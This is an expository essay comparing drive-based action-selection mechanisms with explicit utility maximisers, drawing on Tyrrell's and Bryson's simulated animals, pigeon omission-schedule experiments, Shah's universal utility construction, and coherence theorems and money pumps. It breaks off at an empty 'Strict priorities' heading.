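Cues made a similar but smaller difference. Tyrrell's first Hull-style animal calculated its pressure to drink from thirst alone, so it walked past good water whenever another need was slightly stronger. It also tended to abandon a courtship halfway, because its pressure to mate did not rise as the animal got closer to a female. Adding cues to the calculation fixed both problems.

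### What a perfect animal would do

Nobody knows how often a perfect animal would mate in this world. Tyrrell explains how one could work out its choices in a much simpler one, if it had a fixed lifespan. The calculation starts at the end of the animal's life, when the number of matings in each possible state is known, and works backwards one step at a time:

V(*s*) = the highest value, over all actions *a*, of Σ P(next state given *s* and *a*) × V(next state)

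V(*s*) is the expected number of matings for an animal that is in state *s* and always chooses the best action from then on. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 12 matings with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 3 with probability 0.3. That action's value is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = 9.3. If another action reaches the better state with probability 0.4 and the worse one otherwise, its value is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6. The perfect animal takes the first action, so its present state is worth 9.3, and that figure is used in the calculation for the previous time step.

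This animal would be an explicit maximiser with matings as its utility. Tyrrell gives three reasons why nobody can build it for the simulated world. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible states, even after coarse rounding. The animal's lifespan is not fixed, so the calculation has no definite point to start from. The probabilities of moving between states are too hard to calculate accurately.

Tyrrell therefore treats the pressures in every mechanism as rough substitutes for expected future matings. The pressures rise with things that tend to affect those matings, such as an immediate gain in health, a risk of dying soon or an opportunity that may not return. The scores measure how well a designer's substitutes work on average, but not how much better an animal could do. Bryson soon showed that even the best of Tyrrell's mechanisms could be improved.

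### Edmund in the same worlds

Bryson disputed the free-flow hierarchy's principle that an agent should keep all its information until it chooses an action. Edmund discards most of that information because it uses a fixed order of priorities and pass-or-fail triggers. She wrote the program in about six working days spread over three weeks.

Bryson began with an animal that only pursued mates. On average, it lived less than half a day but mated slightly more than twice, several times as often as the best version of Maes's network. She then added other behaviours one at a time and tested each addition over roughly 800 lives. This brought the score to about 65% of the free-flow hierarchy's.

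Bryson then watched individual animals on the screen and found out how they were dying. Many froze when a predator came near, which is sensible with birds of prey, but cats on the ground caught and killed them. She therefore stopped the animal from freezing when it perceived a cat. The animal also spent too much time near shelter, so she reduced its preference for shelter, but it then wandered so far that it couldn't find its den at nightfall. She added a rule that sent it towards home whenever it was getting lost. Other animals fell off cliffs or blundered into harmless herds while chasing females, so she changed how they chose a direction during the chase.

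Other faults could not be repaired this way. The animal often perceived predators that did not exist. If it reacted to every sighting, it had little time to mate, but if it ignored too many, it died young. Six thresholds governed this balance: four for detecting predators, one for seeking shelter and one for avoiding dangerous places. Bryson ran 4,400 trials with random values for all six, then used linear regression to check whether the score rose or fell steadily with each threshold. The regression was uninformative because the effects were not linear and each threshold's effect depended on the others. She instead took the settings from the few most successful trials and ran each set 800 more times. The best set raised the average score by 25%.

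Edmund now beat the free-flow hierarchy everywhere except in the world where movement used less energy. Bryson read the simulator's code to find out what was different there, guessed that her animal was spending too much time grazing or making itself too visible while grazing, and simplified how it fed and fled. She then ran the final comparison, using Tyrrell's code for the free-flow hierarchy, and repeated it with much less food. The initial supply of fruit, for example, fell from a range of 50–81 to 5–35.

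| World | Edmund, normal food | Free-flow, normal food | Edmund, scarce food | Free-flow, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Perception changed | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Navigation changed | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Movement changed | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, Edmund's lead across the four worlds combined is not statistically significant, although the differences within each world are. The gap between the designs was much clearer when food was scarce. In the standard world, scarcity lowered Edmund's score by about a tenth and the free-flow hierarchy's by about two-fifths. In the world where movement was less demanding, however, the free-flow hierarchy stayed ahead even when food was scarce. Strangely, with navigation changed, Edmund's animal mated more often when it had less to eat, and Bryson offers no explanation.

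Her other argument is that Edmund is smaller than the free-flow hierarchy. Edmund has 26 thresholds, and all but six are set to one of four round numbers between 0.2 and 0.8. The free-flow hierarchy has 264 weights. Most are 1 or −1, but the other 75 take 37 different values. Edmund therefore has roughly 6 numbers that someone had to choose with any care, compared with roughly 75 for the hierarchy.

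This count slightly understates Edmund's complexity, because some of it lies outside the thresholds. After the repair for cliffs and herds, the routine that picks a direction during a chase has to take account of the female and the hazards together. The routine therefore makes a small compromise between needs, which Edmund was supposed to do without, even though the list of priorities treats it as a single step. Edmund is still clearly the smaller design, and it did about as well when food was plentiful and usually better when food was scarce.

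### How far the scores can be trusted

Tyrrell compares the simulation to a canary in a coal mine. If a mechanism fails there, the designer should look for the cause, but the failure alone does not prove that the mechanism would fail elsewhere. The most secure conclusions are therefore those where Tyrrell found a cause that would also operate in other environments. A pressure that accumulates over time will drift from the need it represents. A network that treats one need the same as three will assign the wrong value to actions that serve several needs. An agent that values approaching food as much as eating it will have trouble stopping to eat.

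The ranking of the better mechanisms is much weaker evidence. Tyrrell tuned all five by hand, including the one Tyrrell had extended and later recommended. Bryson tuned Edmund, partly by using knowledge of the simulator's code, and ran the free-flow hierarchy with weights Tyrrell had chosen for worlds with more food. A few more weeks of work on either design might have changed the order. The experiments also ignored how much computation each mechanism needed, left out nearly all social behaviour and let every animal read its own needs reliably.

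Bryson's result refutes the claim that an agent in a dangerous and changing world must weigh all its needs at every step to do well. It doesn't show that ignoring information is better in general, since the free-flow hierarchy won in one world under both food supplies.

### Planners and learners

Tyrrell left out planning systems because they tended to make a plan and follow it blindly, and in the simulated world another animal may eat the food or a predator may appear before the plan is finished. This objection doesn't apply to a maximiser that recalculates at every step, and Tyrrell mentions a planner of the time that continually revised its plan. The enormous number of states is a more serious obstacle, but it rules out only an exact solution. Programs that examine a small sample of possible futures have beaten the best human players at Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. However,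 the rules of Go are known exactly, while a similar program for the animal would need a model of its world.

The tests included no learning systems because an animal that starts with no knowledge would die the first time it experimented with a predator or a cliff. This is a good objection to learning within a single life, but a program could learn over thousands of simulated lives, carrying its knowledge from each to the next. Tyrrell's simulator was fast enough to run 6,600 lives per mechanism. A few years later, Humphrys (1997) argued in *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning* that researchers had overlooked reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its choices by trial and error, as a way of settling conflicts between goals. Much of the later work combines drives with reinforcement learning. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, reviews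 models in which drives supply the reward and the agent learns what to do.

*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (2022) offers a more recent but partial comparison, from research on human decisions. In its task, players earn points by seeking rewards and avoiding punishments, and the current goals often change. The researchers simulated several strategies 2,000 times each. A planner used what it had learned about each action's likely results to choose the best action for the current goals, while a shortcut kept pursuing the same goals after they had changed. The planner earned around 40% more than the shortcut and 15% less than an ideal player that knew the true probabilities. A simple learner that used no model of the task needed the least computation and earned the least.

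The shortcut is cruder than a drive system, which responds when the animal's needs change, so the 40% figure does not show how much Tyrrell's or Bryson's animals lost by not planning. The figure also depends on the task, because the researchers attribute much of the planner's advantage to the goals switching on 41.8% of trials. A player whose goals rarely changed would lose much less by sticking to them.

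## Whether a drive system is a utility maximiser in other words

A planner and a drive system can behave identically for long stretches, because needs and cues usually prompt actions that have good consequences. A hungry agent that sees food, for example, normally has good reason to approach it. The two designs behave differently when cues prompt one action but another would have better consequences.

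### Valuing a sequence of actions

The calculation for Tyrrell's perfect animal worked backwards from a fixed end of life and counted only matings. A more general version adds up rewards along the way and needs no fixed end:

Q(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ P(next state given *s* and *a*) × (highest Q available in the next state)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best action at every later step. The immediate reward is *r*, and *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of the next state depends on the state after it, so a single number reflects the rewards from a whole sequence of actions.

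Suppose a dog faces food on the far side of a fence. It can reach the food in six steps by going round the fence, but the first step takes it away from the food. If the meal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, that first step is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A step towards the fence is worth only 0.9⁷, or 0.48, because the dog has to retrace it and so reaches the food two steps later. A maximising dog therefore starts by moving away from the food.

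The pressure toward an action does not depend on the state the action would lead to. Suppose the dog's hunger is 0.8 and the food ahead has a cue strength of 0.9. Khan's rule multiplies need by one plus the cue, so going forward gets a pressure of 1.52. Turning away gets only 0.8 because no food is in view in that direction, so the drive-based dog goes forward and runs into the fence.

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's observation of real dogs separated from food by a fence. Dogs released far from the food ran round the fence and ate, but those released close to the fence ran straight at the food and failed to reach it. A plan competing with a pull that grows as the food gets nearer would produce this pattern.

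### Pigeons that peck away their food

In 1968 the psychologists Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, for several seconds before giving pigeons grain. The birds got the grain whatever they did. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026), 68 of the 70 birds still pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, and most began between trials 20 and 40. Birds in control groups, for which the light did not come before food, did not reliably peck.

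The birds lost no food by pecking this way, so a maximiser would have no strong reason to peck or to refrain. In 1969 Williams and Williams made one change, now known as an omission schedule. If the bird pecked the lit key, the light went out and no food came on that trial. If it did not peck, the food came as before.

The table shows both designs applied to a bird with a hunger of 0.8 and a key with a cue strength of 0.9. Food is worth 1 and arrives one step after the choice. The values leave out later trials.

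| | Pressure to peck | Value of pecking | Value of not pecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food comes regardless | 1.52 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A peck cancels the food | 1.52 | 0 | 0.9 |

The new rule removes all the value of pecking but leaves the pressure to peck unchanged. Most of the birds kept pecking, though less than before. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) report in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that only one bird in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the available food.

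Perhaps the pecks brought the birds something else they valued. On trials without a peck, the light went out just as the food arrived, so the birds may have come to like the light going out, which a peck also caused. Schwartz, in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, tested this idea on four new pigeons. The light now stayed on until the grain was taken away, so the light going out marked the end of the meal. For two of the birds, a peck cancelled the food but had no effect on the light.

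The birds now pecked on between 47% and 66% of trials, more often than ten of the thirteen birds did in the original procedure. They should have pecked much less if they had been pecking to turn off the light. The two birds whose pecks did not affect the light pecked most of all.

A later study by Sanabria and colleagues found much less persistence. Their pigeons soon pecked about as rarely as birds do when a light is no longer connected with food. The light in this study stayed on after a peck, but that can hardly explain the whole difference, since Schwartz's two birds pecked on about two-thirds of trials under a similar arrangement. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that pigeons differ in how strongly food cues attract them.

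### A reflex added to learned values

Dayan and colleagues modelled the pecking bird as a learner with a reflex. The learning part stores three numbers: the average value of not pecking (*q*N), the average value of pecking (*q*P) and the average food per trial (*v*). After each trial, it moves the relevant numbers a little towards what the bird just received. Without the reflex, the probability of not pecking is

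P(not peck) = σ(μ × (*q*N − *q*P))

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and μ sets how consistently the bird takes the better option. Under the omission rule, *q*N approaches 1 and *q*P approaches 0. If μ is 5, the bird eventually refrains on 99% of trials.

The reflex adds a pull towards pecking that is proportional to *v*, the food the bird has come to expect when the light is on. A weight ω between 0 and 1 divides control between the reflex and the learned values:

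P(not peck) = σ(μ × ((1 − ω) × (*q*N − *q*P) − ω × *v*))

The bird refrains on about 95% of trials when ω = 0.2 and loses little food, but when ω = 0.8 it refrains on only about 38% and loses more than half.

The bird's rate of refraining settles at an intermediate level because success strengthens the reflex to peck. If this bird refrained on 90% of trials, *v* would be 0.9 and the reflex would have a strength of 0.72, against 0.2 for the learned values, so it would start pecking again. If it pecked on nearly every trial, *v* would fall almost to zero and the learned values would be stronger, so it would refrain more often. Raising μ from 5 to 50 makes the bird with ω = 0.8 follow the stronger influence more consistently, and it does worse as a result, refraining on only about 27% of trials.

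The same weighting can pull an agent off its route. Dayan and colleagues simulated an agent heading for food in a small maze, then switched on a light elsewhere that the agent associated with food. At a low ω it still went to the food, and at a high ω it went to the light from almost anywhere. At intermediate values, its destination depended on where it started.

The model bird has learned the right values, with *q*N close to 1 and *q*P close to 0, but it still pecks. An engineer who assumed that these two numbers in its memory controlled its behaviour would predict the wrong action on most trials. An explicit maximiser has to compute values and act on them.

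### The changed-consequence test

The omission schedule suggests a test for any agent, which is to change what an action leads to, leave the needs and cues alone, and see whether the choice changes. The earlier delivery robot example was one such test. When the parcel's address was next door instead of far away, the maximiser switched from charging to delivering, but the drive robot with the doubled battery weight did not.

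The agent must have a way to find out about the change. A maximiser that wrongly believes a long trip is safe will still set off, and this failure comes from its information rather than its design. The agent may also need time to adjust. A planner that learns of the new rule can change its next choice, but an agent that relies on stored values has to unlearn them. If pecking has a stored value of 1 and each unrewarded peck removes a fifth of what remains, the value falls below 0.1 after eleven pecks. A drive system whose formula leaves out the consequence will not change, however long the test lasts.

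Practice may also change the result. In 1961 Breland and Breland described animals that had learned to drop an object into a chute for food and did this well at first, but later could not let go of the object. Dayan and colleagues suggest that planning gives way to habit with practice, and that reflexes interfere more easily with habits because habits involve no explicit prediction of what will go wrong. If so, an animal could pass the test early in training and fail it later.

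Leaving the cues alone is the hardest condition to meet, because animals learn what cues mean. Williams and Williams added a second key that lit up at the same time as the first but did nothing when pecked. The birds moved most of their pecks to this harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles, the birds soon switched too. The switch could be a response to consequences, but the harmless key had also become the better signal of food, because food always followed it, whereas food followed the other key only when the bird did not peck it.

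Lesaint and colleagues reproduced the switching with a model that adds the outputs of a planner and a system that is simply attracted to signals of food. The planner rated approaching the two keys equally, since a bird at either key could still get the food by not pecking the wrong one. The preference between the keys therefore came from the attraction to signals.

Schwartz and Williams controlled for this in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*. On some trials the key was red and a peck cancelled the food. On others the key was white and pecking made no difference, but food came as often as the bird had earned it on red trials, so both colours were equally good signals of food. The cancelling rule still affected the birds' pecking but did not stop it. So the birds had learned something about the consequences of pecking, and ignorance cannot fully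 explain why they continued. They partly pass the test, as a mixture of learned values and reflex would.

### Whether a weighted sum of drives is a utility function

One could argue that drive systems and utility maximisers differ only in how they are described. On this view, the weighted sum of any set of urges is a utility function, so a drive system that takes the action with the highest sum is maximising utility, even if its designer calls that sum "pressure".

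Many drive systems compute a sum and so maximise something, though some, such as Edmund, use fixed priorities instead. But a pressure scores an action by the needs and cues present now, whereas a utility function scores outcomes. One can check whether a pressure can stand in for a utility function by looking for utilities that would produce the same choices.

The original delivery robot, with pressures of 0.30 for charging and 0.45 for delivering, delivers first even when there is a 20% risk of its battery going flat. A maximiser would do the same if it gave a flat battery a utility of 0 instead of −10, so this example is consistent with the claim that a drive system is a utility maximiser in other words.

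Now someone switches on a lamp above the charger. The robot sees the charger more clearly, so the charger's cue rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Charging now has a pressure of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the robot charges first. The charger is no closer and the trip is no safer, so the possible outcomes and their probabilities haven't changed, and neither have the expected utilities. A maximiser that knows these probabilities can choose differently in the two cases only if it is indifferent between charging and delivering.

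The lamp has the same effect on a trip with no risk, because the pressure formula does not include risk. On that trip, indifference means that delivering now and delivering after charging have equal utility. Indifference on the risky trip then means that going flat also has that utility. Only a utility function that makes all three outcomes equally good fits the robot's behaviour, and that function would fit any other behaviour just as well.

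A defender can rescue the reply by describing the outcomes more finely. "Delivering after charging under a lamp" could count as a different outcome from "delivering after charging in the dark", with a higher utility. The mathematics allows this, but the new utilities record how the robot reacts to lamps, which the defender had to learn from the pressure formula or by watching the robot. If floor colour also affects the cue, the outcomes will have to include it too.

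### A utility function for every policy

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, takes this refinement as far as it can go. Let *h* be the agent's whole history up to now, and let the utility function be

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A utility function can assign 1 to each step at which an agent follows its policy and 0 to each step at which it does not. Over a hundred steps, an agent that always follows the policy scores 100, and one that departs from it even once scores at most 99. Any policy therefore maximises the utility function defined from it in this way. The agent need not predict anything, because the utility depends on the action and not on its consequences.

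The delivery robot gets a utility of 1 for delivering when the lamp is off and 1 for charging when the lamp is on. In Shah's own examples, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching at each moment, and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A maximises one that rewards such actions. Shah notes that others had already published the construction.

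The construction fits every policy, so it rules out no behaviour. Suppose an observer has recorded all the delivery robot's choices for a month. One utility function gives 1 to every recorded choice and to charging tomorrow, while another gives 1 to every recorded choice and to delivering tomorrow. Both fit the record. The observer has to know what the robot will do tomorrow to pick the right one, so the utility function doesn't help predict it.

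The formula assumes that the policy picks one action after each history. Giving a utility of 1 to every action the agent might take extends it to an agent that chooses at random, such as the model pigeon. Pecking and not pecking then have equal utility, so the bird's policy is still optimal, but so is every other way of mixing the two, and the utility function cannot explain how often the bird pecks.

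A utility function over a short list of outcomes, by contrast, can fail to fit the robot's behaviour. If someone proposes that the robot values prompt deliveries at 1, late ones at 0.7 and flat batteries at −10, a single long trip without charging counts against the proposal. Shah similarly argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, whose axioms the next section examines, implies little of interest when the outcomes are complete histories of the universe, but can imply more when they are states of the world at one time.

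### When several drives reduce to one number

An agent with many drives can still be a maximiser in the ordinary sense. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) criticise the idea that a single reward can express every goal, but they concede in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that having several drives does not by itself refute it.

In the simplest case, a fixed function combines all the deficits into one total drive, such as the sum of their squares. An animal with an energy deficit of 0.3 and a water deficit of 0.4 then has a total drive of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. An animal that lacks only water, with a deficit of 0.5, also has a total of 0.25, so the two conditions count as equally bad. An agent that predicts the deficits each action will lead to and picks the action with the lowest expected total is an explicit maximiser whose utility is minus the total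 drive.

The function also fixes the agent's attitude to risk. If one action leaves a deficit of 0.4 for certain and another leaves either 0 or 0.8 with equal probability, the average deficit is 0.4 for both. But the squared deficit averages 0.16 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so this agent chooses the first. The arithmetic is similar when a designer uses each reduction in drive as a reward for learning. The rewards then add up to the total reduction.

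This agent uses the combined number to score predicted conditions of its body, while the delivery robot uses it to score actions by the cues in view. Even when both start from the same deficits and weights, only this agent would ignore the lamp.

A utility function can also represent drives whose weights change with circumstances. Suppose a robot's battery deficit matters twice as much at night because the charging stations are harder to reach. A utility function can express this, but only if it depends on time of day as well as battery level. Hamidi and Deacon describe this as absorbing the weights into the state, the description of the situation on which rewards and choices depend.

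Sometimes the missing information is about the past. An animal that wants exactly ten units of food should take a large fruit if it has eaten two units and leave it if it has eaten nine, though its surroundings look the same both times. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* handles such goals by adding a "stock" to the state. Without discounting, the stock is the total of past rewards plus a starting value that the designer can choose. In experiments with a single agent trained to play the video game Pong, changing the starting stock set the score it aimed for. Adding information to the state also works for an animal that goes on eating because it was already eating. Bryson's latch records whether the animal was already eating in one bit, and adding that bit to the state lets a maximiser treat the two cases differently.

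Each addition to the state lets the utility function fit more behaviour but makes it less able to predict behaviour nobody has yet seen. Adding the time of day or a running total reduces its predictive power only slightly. If the designer keeps adding until the state contains the agent's entire history, and lets the utilities vary freely, the result is Shah's construction.

For Hamidi and Deacon, the real difficulty is that bodily variables have lethal extremes. They argue that a drive therefore often works as a condition to meet, not as a quantity to trade against others. Suppose an animal can feed in the bushes or in an open field, and must keep its average daily risk of death to 2%.

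| Strategy | Average food per day | Average risk per day | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bushes | 2 | 0% | Yes |
| Always open field | 10 | 4% | No |
| Toss a coin each day | 6 | 2% | Yes |

Tossing a coin is the best permitted strategy. Suppose a single score subtracts some penalty from the food for each percentage point of risk. If the penalty is below 2 units, the open field always scores higher, and if it is above 2, the bushes do. At exactly 2, every way of dividing the days between the two places scores the same, so the coin toss scores no higher than living in the open field, which breaks the limit.

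The limit can also reverse a preference. If the animal must always use either the bushes or the field, it picks the bushes because the field is too dangerous. Now suppose that, whichever it picks, it will spend a random half of its days safely in its den without food. The field then offers 5 units at a 2% risk, against 1 unit from the bushes, so the animal picks the field. A maximiser would not switch, because the days in the den affect both options equally. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that no single reward, maximised on average, can represent such a goal.

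That conclusion is about the goal, and particular behaviour can still be described as maximising a reward. An animal that remembered the previous day could alternate between bushes and field instead of tossing a coin, and someone could write a reward for alternating. But they would need to know the best strategy before they could write it. If the limit were raised to 3%, the animal should spend three days in four in the field, and someone would have to write a new reward.

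It is also unclear how many artificial drive systems have goals of this kind. The pressures in Tyrrell's programs rise with danger, but nothing in the programs keeps the average risk below a limit. Hamidi and Deacon's argument applies to an agent that enforces such a limit, and an agent with several drives might not enforce one.

### Three claims about maximising utility

"This agent maximises expected utility" can mean that the agent computes the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest. It can also mean that all its choices, however it makes them, fit some utility function, either over a short list of outcomes or over whole histories. The delivery robots illustrate how one of these claims can be true when another is false.

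| Robot | Computes expected utilities and acts on them | Choices fit utilities over deliveries and flat batteries | Choices fit some utility over histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drive robot with enough well-chosen terms to match the maximiser on every trip | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drive robot that reacts to the lamp | No | Only if all outcomes are equally good | Yes |

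Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. To establish the first, an engineer has to examine the program or find out in some other way how it reaches its choices. Failing the changed-consequence test can be evidence against the first claim, but passing doesn't establish it, because the designer may simply have put the right terms into a pressure formula. A record of choices is enough to establish the second claim if it covers enough situations and the observer fixes the list of outcomes in advance. The third claim needs no evidence, since it is true of every agent.

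The pigeons are harder to classify. If their only outcomes are food and no food, and they prefer food, a bird that knows the rule should never peck. One could add a utility for pecking a key that signals food. Dayan and colleagues' formula has almost this form, with the expected food *v* determining how strongly the bird is drawn to peck. This small addition has some experimental support, because animals will press a lever to switch on a light that has accompanied food, even when no food follows. Dayan and colleagues interpret this differently. They propose that the learned system and the reflex both assign value to the light, but the learned system makes the animal work to turn it on, while the reflex makes the animal approach it once it is lit.

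If the birds were giving up food for the pleasure of pecking, they should peck less when each peck loses them more food. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that the frequency of long pecks changed with their effect on the food supply, as a maximiser's would, but the frequency of short pecks did not. They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding.

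## What coherence theorems prove about drive systems

The lamp example showed that a drive robot's choices may fit no useful utility function over a short list of outcomes. Coherence theorems state the conditions under which an agent's choices do fit one, and a few also cover what the agent can lose if its choices don't. None of them refers to the agent's internal workings, so Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats a preference for A over B as a disposition to choose A when both are available. A drive system has such dispositions even though its program contains no preferences.

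The lamp robot has no single preference between charging and delivering even on this reading, so the tests below keep the cues fixed.

### What the theorems state

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the agent chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. The theorem is that an agent is representable as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

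- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance *p* of A to the same chance of B, when both lotteries give C the rest of the time.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

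The theorem is an "if and only if", so if an agent breaks even one axiom, no utility function over those outcomes has expected values that match its choices. But the theorem does not imply that breaking an axiom makes the agent worse off.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is of the same kind, but it derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Its axioms are also different, but like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it proves nothing about losses.

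Dutch book arguments show that if an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and only then, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of someone who assigns a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 on heads and 70p for a ticket worth £1 on tails. Together the tickets cost £1.30 and pay back £1 however the coin lands. A companion result covers how the agent updates its beliefs. Neither result restricts what the agent wants, so an agent with flawless probabilities could still have circular preferences. A drive robot that stores no probabilities has no beliefs for a Dutch book to exploit.

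The complete class theorem comes closest to linking maximisation with avoiding waste. It concerns policies that choose an action based on an observation. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. In simple cases, the theorem is that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to the circumstances.

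Suppose the delivery robot cannot tell a long trip from a short one. It can see the lamp, but the lamp is on half the time regardless of the trip's length. The table uses the earlier utilities: 1 for a prompt delivery, 0.7 for a delivery after charging and −10 for a flat battery.

| Policy | Expected utility, long trip | Expected utility, short trip |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge first | 0.7 | 0.7 |
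| Always deliver first | −1.2 | 1 |
| Charge first only if the lamp is on | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| Always top up briefly, then deliver | 0.355 | 0.9 |

If charging and delivering are the only actions, nothing dominates the lamp policy. It maximises expected utility for a robot that puts the chance of a long trip at about 14%, because charging and delivering are then equally good and the robot loses nothing by following the lamp. The last row adds a third action, a brief top-up that lowers the value of the delivery to 0.9 and the risk of going flat on a long trip to 5%. Topping up beats the lamp policy on both kinds of trip, so the lamp policy no longer maximises expected utility, whatever probability the robot gives to a long trip.

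This result counts against one drive design, but it depends on utilities that the designer supplied. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), points out that the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. The theorem can show that a robot gets less utility than it could on a scale somebody has already chosen, but not that a robot without such a scale ought to have one.

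### Money pumps

Philosophers use money pumps to argue against breaking an axiom. A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. In Yudkowsky's example, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free. The diner accepts both swaps and ends up with the mushroom slice and one penny less.

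Trades between quantities can have the same effect. Yudkowsky describes Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges would make all three swaps worthwhile.

A money pump is an argument, not a theorem, because it relies on assumptions about how the agent trades. The diner, for instance, must judge each offer without considering what the waiter will offer next. The fullest set of these arguments is in Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends each of the four axioms as a requirement of rationality. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness. Those arguments therefore do not apply to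 an agent that can safely have incomplete preferences.

### Adding up the drives

The simplest drive system has complete and transitive preferences between sure options for as long as its drives stay the same. Suppose an animal's hunger is 0.6 and its thirst is 0.3, and it scores each depot by multiplying the food there by its hunger and the water by its thirst, and adding the results. A depot with 4 units of food and 2 of water scores 3.0, one with 3 of each scores 2.7, and one with 2 of food and 4 of water scores 2.4. The animal's preferences are complete because any two scores are either equal or one is larger, and they are transitive because a score that is larger than a second is also larger than any score below the second.

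A trader cannot money-pump this animal either, provided its score includes the price of each swap. Every swap it accepts raises its total score, so it never pays for a series of swaps that leaves it with only what it had at the start.

The guarantee fails if an option's score depends on what else is available. Suppose a program divides hunger equally among the foods in view, much like the sharing rule that caused trouble in Maes's network. Under this rule, an animal with a hunger of 0.9 and a thirst of 0.5 eats when it sees one food and some water. If a second food appears, each food scores 0.45, so the animal drinks. Its choices between pairs are consistent, but no utility function can account for its switch to drinking when a second food appears.

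Choices between certain outcomes also don't test Independence or Continuity, because both axioms concern gambles. If the animal scores a gamble by averaging the scores of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, it satisfies all four axioms and chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would. Many drive systems have no rule for gambles. They respond to the cue in front of them, so a change in the odds affects their behaviour only through its effect on the cue.

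### Majority votes between drives

Suppose instead that a robot has three drives and chooses between any two sites by majority vote.

| Drive | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | A | B | C |
| Repair | B | C | A |
| Work | C | A | B |

The energy and work drives rank A above B, energy and repair rank B above C, and repair and work rank C above A. Each drive's ranking is transitive, but the robot's preferences form a cycle, which violates Transitivity. If the robot holds a booking for site A, it will pay a coin to swap it for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A, which leaves it with its original booking and three fewer coins.

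A robot that knew these three offers were coming, and that no more would follow, could protect itself by working backwards. If it ever held B, it would pay to return to A, so giving up C for B would in effect mean giving up C for A at a price. Two of its three drives prefer C to A, so it would pay one coin for C and keep it. Philosophers have devised other pumps for agents that look ahead, but these need further assumptions. The simple pump works on the voting robot because it compares only the two sites in the current offer.

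The circle comes from the voting rule, not from having several drives. If each drive gave 2 points to its best site, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst, every site would have 3 points and the robot would be indifferent between them. If the strongest drive took control, the robot would follow that drive's ranking until another drive became stronger. Bales points out that company boards often decide by majority vote and can produce the same circle, which suggests that the fault does little harm in practice or that the benefits of voting outweigh it.

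### Ignoring small probabilities

A designer might want a robot to disregard unlikely events. Suppose a drive scores a gamble by its average payoff but ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.3. The robot then prefers a 50% chance of 10 units, which scores 5, to a sure 4 units. When both chances are halved, the robot's preference reverses, because a 25% chance of 10 units scores 0 and a 50% chance of 4 units scores 2.

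This violates Independence, because halving the chances only mixes each option with the same 50% chance of nothing. It also exposes the robot to a sure loss. Suppose the robot holds a ticket that gives a 50% chance of 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Before the toss, the robot ignores the overall 25% chance of 10, so it pays half a unit to exchange the ticket for one that gives a sure 4 on heads and nothing on tails. If the coin lands tails, the robot has lost half a unit. If it lands heads, the robot prefers a 50% chance of 10 to a sure 4 and pays another half unit to change back, which leaves it with its original ticket and one unit less.

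Drive systems often use cut-offs, as Maes's network and Edmund do. A design that drops everything below a threshold may well violate Independence, depending on how the agent's cues vary with probability.

### Strict priorities

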